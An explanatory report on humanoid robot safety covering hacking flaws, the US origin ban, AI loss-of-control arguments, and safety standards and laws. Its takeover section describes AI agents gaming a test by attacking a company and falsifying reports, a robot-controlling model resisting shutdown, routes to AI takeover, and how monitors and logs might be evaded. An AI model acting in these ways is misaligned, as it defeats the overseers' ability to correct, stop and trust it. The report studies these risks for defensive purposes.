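The best argument for a rule based on origin is that tests cannot remove the risk of a hostile maker. A laboratory may find a robot's software harmless, but the maker can replace that software the following week. Having fewer of the maker's robots in the country limits the damage that the maker, or a government that can give it orders, could do. Emerson Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that keeping the data in the United States would not be enough, because the maker could still withhold updates, switch the robots off or commandeer them. Alden adds that acting early is far cheaper than replacing millions of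 robots later.

The ban does much less against other attackers because it doesn't require any robot to be tested. An American-made humanoid with the same flaws as the G1 would fall outside the listing, while a secure one from Germany would need special approval. The origin test also doesn't consider where the robot was designed. Applicants for approval must disclose where the design and software come from, but much of the form is about ownership, suppliers and plans to build factories in America. The National Law Review says the process looks more like a manufacturing commitment than a technical security audit.

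The G1, which researchers have hijacked in several ways, remains on sale in the United States. The FCC's rules would have stopped its maker, Unitree, from sending out even a security patch, so the FCC issued a waiver on the same day. Until at least 1 January 2029, the waiver permits software updates that protect consumers, but it doesn't cover hardware. Unitree told the team in heise's report that it could fix the radio flaw only in the next hardware generation. American shops could not sell that corrected robot without special approval, though they could go on selling the flawed one.

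KSL's *China warns of retaliation if US sticks with robot ban* reports that within two days, China's commerce ministry called on Washington to withdraw the measures and said China would "resolutely retaliate" if it did not. According to a statement translated by Sinocism, the rule is neutral in name but discriminates against Chinese companies in practice. The objection has some force, since Chinese makers ship nearly all the world's humanoids and the ban also protects American competitors. A Morningstar analyst makes the point about competitors in HotHardware's *US Slams Door On Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Spying Threats*, and Alden, who supports the ban, openly welcomes its value as industrial policy. But a rule can serve commercial interests and still address a real danger, such as the UniPwn flaws.

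Over time, the ban should reduce the number of robots in America that a foreign maker could control. It doesn't address falls, hard blows or AI errors, and it leaves the robots already there as vulnerable as before. It may also move the problem to Europe, since Koetsier reports that the research firm IDC expects the ban to divert Chinese robots there.

### When the user intends the harm

If an owner orders a humanoid to hit someone and it obeys, there may be no defect for a safety inspector to find. Product safety rules require the maker to ensure that a product is safe when people use it as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways, such as standing on the top step of a ladder. They cannot make the maker responsible for everything a determined owner might do. Criminal law can punish the owner, but usually only after the injury.

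A maker can still make deliberate harm more difficult. But the RoboHarm tests showed that an AI's refusals are unreliable, and software locks are weak against an owner with time and full access to the robot. According to heise, researchers needed about two weeks of intensive work to bypass the software limits on the cheaper version of the G1, and one result was the robot that punched the dummy.

Stronger locks would also make it harder for owners to protect themselves. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that owners currently have to hack a Unitree robot to make it properly secure, which a perfect lock would prevent. A weaker motor avoids this problem, because no software change can make it push harder than its hardware allows.

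Police forces are already testing robots, so far mostly robot dogs. Nottinghamshire Police in the UK has been trying out Unitree robots for situations such as armed sieges, according to BeyondMachines. IEEE Spectrum identifies one of them as a Go2, a model with the UniPwn flaws, and Makris says the force ignored attempts to warn it. Even an unarmed robot could endanger people at a siege if a hacker used its camera to see where officers were standing.

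Safety limits on force make little sense for a robot that an army wants to use as a weapon, because it is meant to injure people. The EU's Machinery Directive excludes machinery specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes, and the FCC's listing does not restrict federal purchases. Such robots instead fall under the laws of war and the rules on police use of force, which govern the people who decide to use them.

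An ordinary humanoid that a police force buys and later arms is a harder problem. Its maker may have shown that it is safe in a warehouse, but nobody has assessed it with a weapon. The safety case should explicitly exclude armed use, and the maker should say whether it sells to armed forces and what it will do if a customer fits a weapon. The maker could put some pressure on that customer by ending updates and repairs, but this would not disarm the robot.

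### What an assessor should ask for

EU law is turning some of the measures below into legal duties, but an assessor can ask for all of them now.

| Measure | What it guards against | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed updates, so that the robot installs only software with the maker's digital signature | An intruder who installs altered software | Try to install altered software and old versions with known flaws |
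| A local stop that works offline | An intruder who blocks or ignores stop commands | Disconnect the network, give testers control of the main computer, then press the stop |
| Outside security testing | Flaws that the maker has missed or kept quiet | Read the full report, and check that it covers the robot, the phone app and the cloud service |
| A patching duty | Known flaws that stay open for years | Ask for a deadline for fixes, a date when support ends, and proof that earlier fixes reached robots in use |
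| Limits on fleet-wide commands | One stolen password or bad update that reaches every robot | Use access to one robot to try to command another |

Laflamme spent about three months on the G1, so an outside test that finds nothing in one week is weak evidence that a robot is secure. Testers also need the same access an attacker could buy, which for a humanoid on general sale means at least one complete robot to take apart.

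A signature proves only that an update came from someone who holds the maker's key. It doesn't help if the maker is hostile or a thief has copied the key, so updates should go out in stages. If the maker of 50,000 robots first sends an update to 500 of them and waits a week, a harmful change that takes effect immediately reaches only 1% of the fleet. Staging would not catch a backdoor that stays inactive until someone triggers it.

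A legged robot's controlled stop relies on software, which an intruder may have changed. The robot therefore also needs a switch that physically cuts the power and works even if the intruder controls every onboard computer. Cutting the power makes the robot fall, so people nearby need to know which button does this.

A remote command that stops every robot at once could halt an attack spreading through a fleet. Someone who misused it could also make thousands of legged robots collapse at the same moment, some of them on stairs or beside children. The maker should require at least two people to approve each use, and the command should make each robot sit down before its power goes off.

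## Whether large robot fleets would make loss of control over AI worse

A command that moves every robot in a fleet is dangerous if a hacker sends it, and would also be dangerous if the AI running the robots sent it for its own purposes. The play *R.U.R.* depicted a robot rebellion a century ago, and some researchers now defend a more careful version of that fear.

### What the polls found

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The poll surveyed 1,202 people, according to Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026),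 published twelve days earlier, also found that more Americans worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI doing so on its own, though most worried about each.

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

These questions were about AI in general, so they don't show how many people fear a robot uprising. But the greater fear of human misuse resembles Hexagon's finding that hacking and misuse worried people more than malfunction.

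### The argument, step by step

The argument doesn't require robots that hate people or become conscious. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An advanced AI may act against its operators' instructions.
2. AI now depends on people for physical work, such as running power stations and making chips, so an AI that killed everyone would also shut itself down.
3. Large numbers of general-purpose robots would weaken that dependence.
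4. Robot fleets therefore raise the stakes if people lose control of an AI in this way.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, sets out much of this reasoning in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Cotra defines a "self-sufficient" AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need its own power stations, chip factories and robots. An AI would have to become self-sufficient before it could wipe out humanity and survive. In January 2026, Cotra thought AI would more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years.

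*The Industrial Explosion*, which Davidson and Hadshar (2025) call a rough research note, examines how quickly robots could multiply once machines do all physical work, including building more machines. They tentatively estimate that, if AI already supplies abundant mental labour, the number of robots could at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. They argue that faster growth could let an AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover depend on controlling new physical infrastructure.

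The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects a robot economy run by superintelligent AI to end in AI takeover and human extinction unless people change course. In Luisa Rodriguez's summary, the AI would take over and wipe out humanity because it could pursue its goals better without people. Countries and companies would still have a strong reason to build such an economy, since the first to do so would gain a huge economic and military advantage.

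### Whether an AI would disobey

The best evidence that an AI might act against its operators' instructions comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. An agent is an AI that carries out long tasks on its own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages through a shared software store. About 700 of them joined the attack.

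Many of these agents had been given hacking tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked their own scores on experiments to get information for the group, and in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents falsified small parts of their accounts of what they had done.

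The incident is strong evidence that AI systems can disobey, and do so together. It is much weaker evidence that they want survival or power, because these agents were pursuing a test score. Cotra, a leading proponent of the argument, was one of the three investigators and so helped write the account of its best evidence. The investigators also had to rely for much of the reading on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. But OpenAI itself described the models' actions as unintended, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

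Whether the July incident counts as a "loss of control" depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published five months earlier, uses the term only for cases with no clear path to regaining control, and it judged that AI systems could not yet cause one. A United Nations panel uses the term for cases where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI, and this definition fits the incident better. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told an audience in November that such events were already happening but "so far they're occurring in cyberspace".

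The attack on Hugging Face involved only software, and no humanoid robot is known to have acted on aims of its own. A humanoid filmed thrashing on the floor at a Beijing conference in August had reportedly lost its remote connection, and Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributes its movements to a malfunction. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) notes that the clip from the shop in Saratov doesn't show that the robot itself decided to attack the customer.

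The closest case is an experiment in Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, in which a language model controlling a robot dog on patrol sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown after it saw a person press the button. Google DeepMind researchers had attributed similar results in software to ambiguous instructions, according to BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*. Ambiguity may explain much of the behaviour, though the cause makes little difference to a person trying to stop a robot. In Palisade's simulated trials, the model still sometimes resisted when explicitly told to allow shutdown.

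### How much AI still needs people

AI currently depends on people almost completely. The research group AI Impacts notes that people run the power grid, make its spare parts and replace AI chips, which last about five to seven years. Much of the knowledge needed to make those chips exists only in engineers' heads. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that if people stopped working in any major sector, such as farming, its output would fall to nothing because the machines would sit idle. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people.

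AI Impacts concludes that an AI with long-term goals would be gambling recklessly if it killed everyone before proving it could do all this work. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than one lying about its aims.

This safeguard may not last. Cotra expects companies to train AI to run chip factories and power stations because doing so would be profitable. An AI trained this way would not need to practise in secret, and nobody would find the training suspicious.

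### Whether humanoid robots would change this

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics, doubts that robots will replace people soon. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10% and gives 50 years as a middle estimate. Lee argues that robot hands are far less capable than human ones, and that a robot isn't worth buying if it goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor. Six years ago Lee expected sidewalk delivery robots to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't widespread, even though they worked well.

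Lee also thinks that automation leaves many small jobs for people. A machine may do 99% of the work in a mine in Chile, but someone has to be at that mine to do the rest. Across a modern economy, these jobs would take far more than a few thousand people.

Cotra replies that software probably limits today's humanoids more than their bodies do. If so, a better AI could immediately use the robots already built, and fast growth in production would supply many more.

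Suppose that makers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their shipments every year. By the end of 2036 they will have built about 100 million. If each robot lasted only a year, the working fleet would still reach that size in 2037. If each lasted only a week, the 2037 fleet would be about 2 million. Poor durability therefore delays a large fleet only slightly unless it is extreme or puts off so many buyers that production stops doubling. Lee's objection about repairs matters most in those two cases, and Lee's delivery robots suggest that weak demand is a real possibility.

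Other machines may matter more than humanoids. Rachman and colleagues estimate that around 5 million industrial robots are in use, dozens for every humanoid, and expect much of the machinery that AI controls in the near future to look less human. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts strong demand for humanoids at first because most equipment is designed for human workers. It adds that redesigning the equipment around specialised robots would later be more efficient, which Davidson and Hadshar also expect. If so, limiting only humanoids would do little to keep AI dependent on people.

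Lee thinks humanoids matter more, because specialised machines leave the last few per cent of the work to people. In Lee's view, a rapid spread of useful humanoids would therefore be the sign that people were becoming dispensable. Cotra concedes that Lee may be right about this last stage. Today's humanoids are far from reaching it, since most of them perform, greet visitors or collect training data. People have to repair them, and even a robot that can plug itself in needs a working power grid.

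### Harm without any robots

An AI could also do enormous harm without robots. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over while still relying on people for physical work, for example by manipulating or coercing them. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers through phones and other sensors before it has robots that can replace them, and they guess this could raise physical output about tenfold. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces, at least a decade before robots could do all the work. But he hopes people wouldn't accept it.

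Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems with roughly human abilities could become so numerous and control so many resources that they would have the advantage over humans if they worked together.

People might also give up control gradually. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies that hand one decision after another to AI because slower rivals lose money, until nobody can manage the economy without it. Each step seems sensible, and no AI has to rebel. Robots would matter because they could do the physical work that people could otherwise refuse to do. Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, warns that if nothing remains that only humans can do, much of what makes civilisation good for people would disappear (quoted in Woodhouse, *The Slow Way*).

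Others doubt that AI could take over at all. Lawfare, in a review of a book that predicts human extinction from AI, calls the book's thesis unproven, partly because nobody has settled whether a disobedient AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher quoted in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, says that nobody can simply drop a superintelligent computer into military or government structures that have evolved over decades. This argument is stronger against a sudden takeover than against a gradual one, in which governments and companies fit AI into those structures themselves.

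If AI can take over without robots, restricting robots will not prevent it. But robots could still make a takeover worse, because an AI that no longer needs people has one less reason to keep them alive. Robots would also reduce the number of people whose help the AI needs. Cotra argues that once this number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could determine whether a takeover succeeds. Large robot fleets would therefore make loss of control more dangerous, but so would every other kind of automation, and today's humanoids add almost nothing to the danger.

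A smaller danger than losing control of civilisation could arrive much sooner. *Embodied AI* (2025) lists misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, among the possible causes of physical harm by robots. If a warehouse scores its robots' AI on crates moved per hour, an AI that cheats as the OpenAI agents did might find a way to switch off the person detection that slows it down. Someone could then be crushed by a crate.

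### What a maker could demonstrate

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. This makes a maker's test results less useful than evidence of how much damage the AI could do if it disobeyed. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, calls for assurance that covers "both the AI itself and the system around it", according to Hindustan Times.

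The maker should first list every person, account and program that can move the robots or change their software, including the AI. Testers could then give the AI an impossible task at a closed site and see whether it can exceed its permissions to get a passing score. They should also check whether robots that are meant to be separate can exchange messages. The OpenAI agents did so through a service that wasn't designed to keep its users apart, and robots in a fleet may share update servers and maps. A separate device should record each robot's actions, because an AI that can edit its own log could hide what it did.

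The physical power switch that guards against hackers also works without the AI's cooperation, but someone has to be there to press it, and at night everyone in a home may be asleep. One solution is to have each robot sit down and switch off unless a system that people run and the AI cannot change renews its permission to operate every ten minutes. Testers could check this by blocking the renewal while the AI orders the robots to keep working. However, a network failure would also stop the fleet, possibly while a robot was helping a care-home resident out of bed.

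The maker should also state how many robots each model controls, since losing control of a model, like a shared security flaw, could affect all of its robots at once. If the maker splits 50,000 robots equally among five models, each as likely to fail as a single model would be, a failure somewhere becomes almost five times as likely but affects only 10,000 robots. This limits the damage only if the models fail independently, so five versions of the same model with different names would offer little protection.

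No robot maker can show how much AI as a whole still depends on people. Cotra proposes mapping every step in producing AI, from generating power to making chips, and tracking how many people each step still needs. A government could collect these figures from power companies and chipmakers. A rapid fall in the number of people needed would give an earlier warning than counting humanoid robots would.

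## Which standards and laws apply, and what they leave out

The safety rules a humanoid robot must meet depend first on where it will work and then on the country. As of December 2026, ISO has not published a safety standard specifically for robots that need power to stay upright. Neither the EU nor the United States generally requires an outside body to approve a humanoid's safety before it goes on sale.

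### Voluntary standards and binding laws

A standard is a technical document that a committee of makers, buyers and safety specialists has agreed on. Companies may ignore it unless a law or a contract requires them to follow it. Laws are binding but usually general. They might require a machine to be stable without specifying how to test for stability.

In the EU, a product that follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The maker may use another method but then has to justify it. In the United States, inspectors and courts can treat a voluntary standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The law still applies where no standard exists, but the maker and anyone checking its work then have no agreed way to show that the robot complies.

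### Factories and warehouses

ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". These robots may have legs or balance on wheels, and may have any number of arms. ISO defines an industrial environment as a workplace where the public is excluded or restricted, so the standard will not cover homes or the public areas of shops. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control, such as a humanoid that a factory worker steers entirely by remote control.

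The text was still a committee draft in mid-2026, with a wider vote to come. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, describes a three-year timetable that began in July 2025, which points to publication in 2028. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* (2026) gave a date of 2026 or 2027, which now looks too early. A second part, on fitting such robots into a particular workplace, will follow. According to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, work on a European version began in January 2026. If the EU later cites that version, it could become a harmonised standard.

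Until then, a maker has to combine standards written for other machines. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the proposal for the new standard, explains why none of them is enough. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and their installation but not the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes balancing robots, as does ISO 26058-1, which ISO is drafting for other industrial mobile robots.

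ISO 10218 is still useful for a humanoid's arms, and its 2025 edition is far more detailed than the previous one. Robot Today reports that the part on installations grew from 72 pages to 223. The United States has adopted the new edition as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which requires companies to assess cyber threats as safety risks.

An American standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, comes closer to covering a walking machine. Prather and Keller (2025) found in the IEEE study group's report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, that it is the only safety standard whose scope does not exclude legged robots. It requires robots to stay stable while travelling, but the only cause of instability it considers is a load that is too heavy or too far from the base, and a humanoid can fall even when it is carrying nothing. Robot Today describes a newer American technical report, TR R15.108,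 that helps makers analyse the hazards of two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. The report is only guidance, but for now it is probably the most useful document for a warehouse humanoid.

### Shops, streets and homes

Outside industry, the closest international standard is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants in the home. It requires makers to design robots to minimise instability, including falls caused by a failure or by foreseeable misuse. Prather and Keller point out that the standard does not address robots that balance themselves or move their feet to stay upright. For stability, it refers makers to two wheelchair standards, which consider only stability in normal use. ISO 13482 gives neither a maximum fall rate for humanoids nor a test to measure it. Two laboratories could therefore follow the standard, test the same humanoid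 in different ways, and reach opposite conclusions.

A revised edition of ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, will cover service robots in personal and commercial use, which should include a robot that serves customers in a pharmacy. It also adds material on functional safety and physical contact with people. iTeh Standards' *ISO/FDIS 13482* gives July 2025 as the registration date of the final draft, but ISO still listed the draft as awaiting approval in June 2026. In the meantime, a robot that dances in a shopping mall fits poorly under a personal care standard, even though most of the known injuries happened at shows.

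The technical report ISO/TR 4448-1 covers robots on pavements and roads, and explicitly includes legged robots. It introduces a "shy distance", the minimum gap a robot should try to keep from untrained bystanders who are not paying attention to it. The report is meant to help governments write rules, so it is not binding until a government writes them.

For homes, the American safety company UL has a voluntary standard, UL 3300, for service, education and entertainment robots. But Prather and Keller say somebody still needs to develop a UL certification for household humanoids.

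| Document | Where it applies | Status | Main gap for a legged humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft in mid-2026, expected in 2028 | Not yet published; excludes homes and robots whose travel is solely remote-controlled |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots and their installations | Published | Does not cover the risks of moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Published | Excludes balancing robots |
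| R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots, US | Published | Considers tipping only from a badly placed or heavy load |
| TR R15.108 | Legged and balancing robots, US | Published guidance | Not mandatory |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots | Published, under revision | No fall limit and no suitable stability test |
| ISO/TR 4448-1 | Pavements and roads | Published guidance | A framework for governments, not a product test |

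All of these documents are voluntary in themselves.

### What the IEEE study group found missing

The IEEE study group had more than 60 members and worked for over a year, according to *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025). The group named stability as the main obstacle to using humanoids around people. No published standard specifies how to measure the stability of a robot that actively balances, or how to test it on uneven floors, under a load or after a push.

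Most safety standards also require that stopping a machine create no new hazards. This is harder with a humanoid, which may need to take another step or throw out an arm to avoid falling, and could hit someone in doing so. The group wants standards to specify which of these movements are acceptable in which surroundings.

It recommends borrowing a method from self-driving cars. The car standard ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for example when a camera works but the software misinterprets the image. Engineers look for situations in which the system's normal behaviour would be unsafe, then add protective functions for them. This method would suit cases such as a robot handing over the wrong tablets while all its parts are working. The group found that such analysis is uncommon in robotics.

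Other gaps concern people's behaviour. A human shape can lead people to expect more understanding than the robot has. A humanoid that speeds up one stage of a production line can also force the workers before and after it to repeat the same movement faster, which raises their risk of strain injuries, and robot safety standards don't cover this. The group also did not decide how often a humanoid may malfunction in each kind of use, and a regulator needs that limit before it can count any test result as a pass.

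Several bodies have begun to write the missing tests. ASTM International's *Proposed ASTM Standard Supports Stability Performance of Legged Robots* describes a method for disturbing a legged robot to see whether it stays up. ISO is preparing ISO 18646-5, a test standard for legged locomotion. In spring 2026, NIST, the American standards institute, proposed a way to check the minimum physical abilities of humanoids, according to The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026). These tests would give assessors comparable measurements, but a safety committee would still have to decide what result is good enough.

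### European law

The Machinery Directive applies to most humanoids sold in the EU, whether for a factory or a home. The Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Both laws require a machine to be stable enough not to overturn or fall in use, and to create no danger if its power supply is interrupted. The Regulation extends the second requirement to the loss of a network connection. A robot arm bolted in place meets these requirements easily, but the maker of a legged robot has to argue that barriers, a controlled collapse or some other measure reduces the risk enough. No harmonised standard establishes which measures are sufficient.

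The manufacturer normally makes this judgement itself. It assesses the risks, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Authorities can ask for the file later and order a recall, but nobody outside the company has to examine an ordinary machine before it goes on sale.

The main exception is that the Regulation requires an independent "notified body" to assess systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. A neural network that detects people and stops the robot could fall into this category, and so could a trained balance controller if preventing a fall counts as a safety function. But the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so a maker could argue that a network no longer evolves once its weights are fixed after training. On that reading, the exception would cover very few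 robots.

Under the European Union's original AI Act, a safety-related AI system in a machine could have had to satisfy both that Act and the machinery rules. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of this overlap. The AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German commission that represents workplace safety in standards work, notes that the change came late in the negotiations and remained contentious for a long time.

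Between January 2027 and August 2028, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will apply in full, but the new AI-specific requirements may not exist yet. In the meantime, makers can use standards written for the AI Act once the first ones are published. EUROGIP cautions that the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

A larger gap may remain after 2028. An AI system in a machine counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the machine itself, and the law requires an outside assessment of the product. Suppose a conventional safety controller handles stopping a humanoid, while a foundation model decides which box it picks up. If the model performs no safety function, the exception for machine learning may not apply, and the robot may need no outside assessment. On that reading, the high-risk requirements might not cover AI that endangers people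 by choosing the wrong action, though the maker would still have to consider the model's errors in its own risk assessment.

Two other EU laws deal with hacking and compensation. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting and to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about them. From 11 December 2027, it will also require secure design and security updates, normally for at least five years. Most products will not need an outside assessment under this law either.

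The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes a manufacturer liable for a defect even if nobody was careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim against the importer. This matters for humanoids because most come from China.

The directive also addresses the problem the family in Xiangyang faced when it could not get the robot's logs. A person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a binding safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. In a very technical case, the court can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely. These rules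 could make poor record-keeping expensive for companies, but they help only after someone has been hurt.

### American law

Federal workplace law places most duties on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA, which enforces the act, has no regulation specifically for robots. Its inspectors apply general rules on guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance, and they can cite a standard such as R15.06 to show that the industry recognised a hazard. Employers must report a death within eight hours, and an amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission within 24 hours.

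The Consumer Product Safety Act is the main law for humanoids in homes. No mandatory federal safety standard exists for household humanoids, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve them before sale. A company must tell the commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, and the commission can seek a recall. Products designed mainly for children aged 12 or younger need testing by an accepted laboratory, but a family robot would normally not count as a children's product, even if it spends all day with a child.

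A maker's claims can also change which rules apply. If it sells the robot to lift disabled people out of bed, the robot may be a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration may have to clear it before sale. A robot with a radio also needs authorisation from the FCC, which now refuses to authorise most new foreign-produced models. That authorisation covers radio interference and national security, but not the risk of the robot falling on someone.

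Injured people can sue under state law. In most states a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous defect without proof of carelessness, though the rules vary. The claimant generally has to prove the defect and how it caused the injury, which can be difficult when the cause lies in a neural network, although American courts give claimants broad access to a company's documents. A large award can push makers to improve a design, but only after someone has been injured and won a case.

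| Law | When it applies | Does an outside body check the robot before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Only certain machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions |
| EU AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 | Through the Machinery Regulation |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 | Not for most products |
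| EU Product Liability Directive | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | No |
| US Occupational Safety and Health Act | Now | No |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Now | Only for children's products |

### China's standards system

China has moved faster than other countries to organise standards specifically for humanoids. On 28 February 2026, a technical committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a standards system with six parts: common foundations, "brain-like" computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. According to the Henan provincial government's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026), more than 120 research institutions, companies and users helped develop it.

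The official accounts describe this system as a plan for writing standards. In an interview in Yang (2026), an official of the committee's secretariat called it a top-level framework for developing later standards. These accounts don't support Robot Today's claim that the system "certifies the robot's intelligence" by giving each machine a grade from Lv1 to Lv5 that stays with it wherever it works. The safety part was still under study in July 2026.

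SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*, from a European office that follows Chinese standards, lists the status of individual projects. It marks the project for grading robot intelligence as cancelled. Most of the national projects on the list were still being drafted or open for comment. The letter Z in their project numbers means they are guidance documents, which are less binding than China's mandatory national standards. Prather and Keller mention a separate Chinese draft that classifies humanoids by intelligence, and the five grades may come from that kind of work.

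Even a capability grade that worked would not show that a robot is safe. In the first RoboHarm test, the most capable model completed the most harmful tasks. IEEE's *Standard for Embodied Intelligence Capability Requirements and Assessment Methodology in Industry*, a project approved in February 2026, is also meant to define levels of capability, so buyers elsewhere may soon also be tempted to read a high grade as a safety rating.

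China's general product law already applies to humanoids. It prohibits products that pose unreasonable dangers and makes producers liable for harm caused by defects. The Beijing municipal government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a platform that can give each humanoid a unique identity from manufacture to recycling. This could make the law easier to enforce if venues had to record accidents under that identity, because investigators could then connect an injury in one city with the same fault in another.

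Robot makers have considerable influence over these rules. Global Times reports that the founder of Unitree and a co-founder of AgiBot are deputy heads of the Chinese committee, and Robot Today reports that experts from Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics help lead the ISO group. Makers know the machines best, but strict limits would cost them money, so a committee needs members who represent the people near the robots.

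### The same robot in a German warehouse and an American home

A legged humanoid that weighs 60 kg and stands 1.7 m tall is close to the average in the study group's survey of more than 160 models. It releases about 500 joules if it topples, according to the simple rod model. In a hypothetical case, an American company builds this robot with enough American parts to stay off the FCC's list. In March 2027, the company sells one to a warehouse near Leipzig and another to a family with a toddler in Ohio.

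| | Warehouse in Germany | Home in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Closest standards | ISO 10218 for the arms, TR R15.108 for falls, the draft of ISO 25785-1 | ISO 13482 and UL 3300 |
| Binding safety law before sale | Machinery Regulation: risk assessment, technical file, CE mark | No specific federal safety standard for the robot |
| Outside approval | A notified body, if machine learning ensures a safety function | FCC authorisation for the radio, but none for physical safety |
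| Duties of the buyer | The employer must assess the risks and instruct the workers | Almost none |
| After an injury | Accident insurance pays the worker; the maker or importer may be liable | The maker may have to report the defect; the family can sue |

In Leipzig, the maker has to explain in writing why a power failure will not endanger anyone. The most convincing answer today is a barrier that keeps workers out of the area where the robot could fall. The employer then has to do its own assessment of the site. Because the robot's cameras could monitor staff, the works council, which represents the employees, also has a say in how the company uses it.

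In Ohio, the maker can follow ISO 13482, but no federal rule requires it to. Nobody has to inspect the house, put up a barrier or check whether the toddler plays where the robot walks. The family depends on the maker's caution and fear of a recall or lawsuit. The law requires much more evidence of safety in the warehouse, which has trained adults and a fence, than in the home, where a small child can crawl under the robot.

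Part of this difference comes from the country where the robot is sold. If the maker sold it to a family in Germany, the Machinery Regulation would still require a risk assessment that considers children. But the family would have no employer or works council to check the assessment, and ISO 25785-1 would not cover their home even after it is published.

### Whether to wait for the standards

Oitzman, an editor at The Robot Report, argued in 2025 that companies could not safely use humanoids alongside people until the new standards were finished. The study group's leader expected that to take another 18 to 36 months. Oitzman thought the delay would ease the pressure to rush robots to market and give developers time to improve them. An early standard also protects careful companies, because rivals cannot undercut them by skipping a required test.

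Humanoids already work in shops and theme parks, although they have no dedicated standards. Prather and Keller argue against blocking the technology entirely until such standards exist, because committees need experience of humanoids near people to write good ones. The preliminary impact limits in ISO/TS 15066 show how hard it is to write a standard before the right experiments have been done. A committee that set a maximum fall rate today would have even less evidence, and might ban useful robots or approve dangerous ones.

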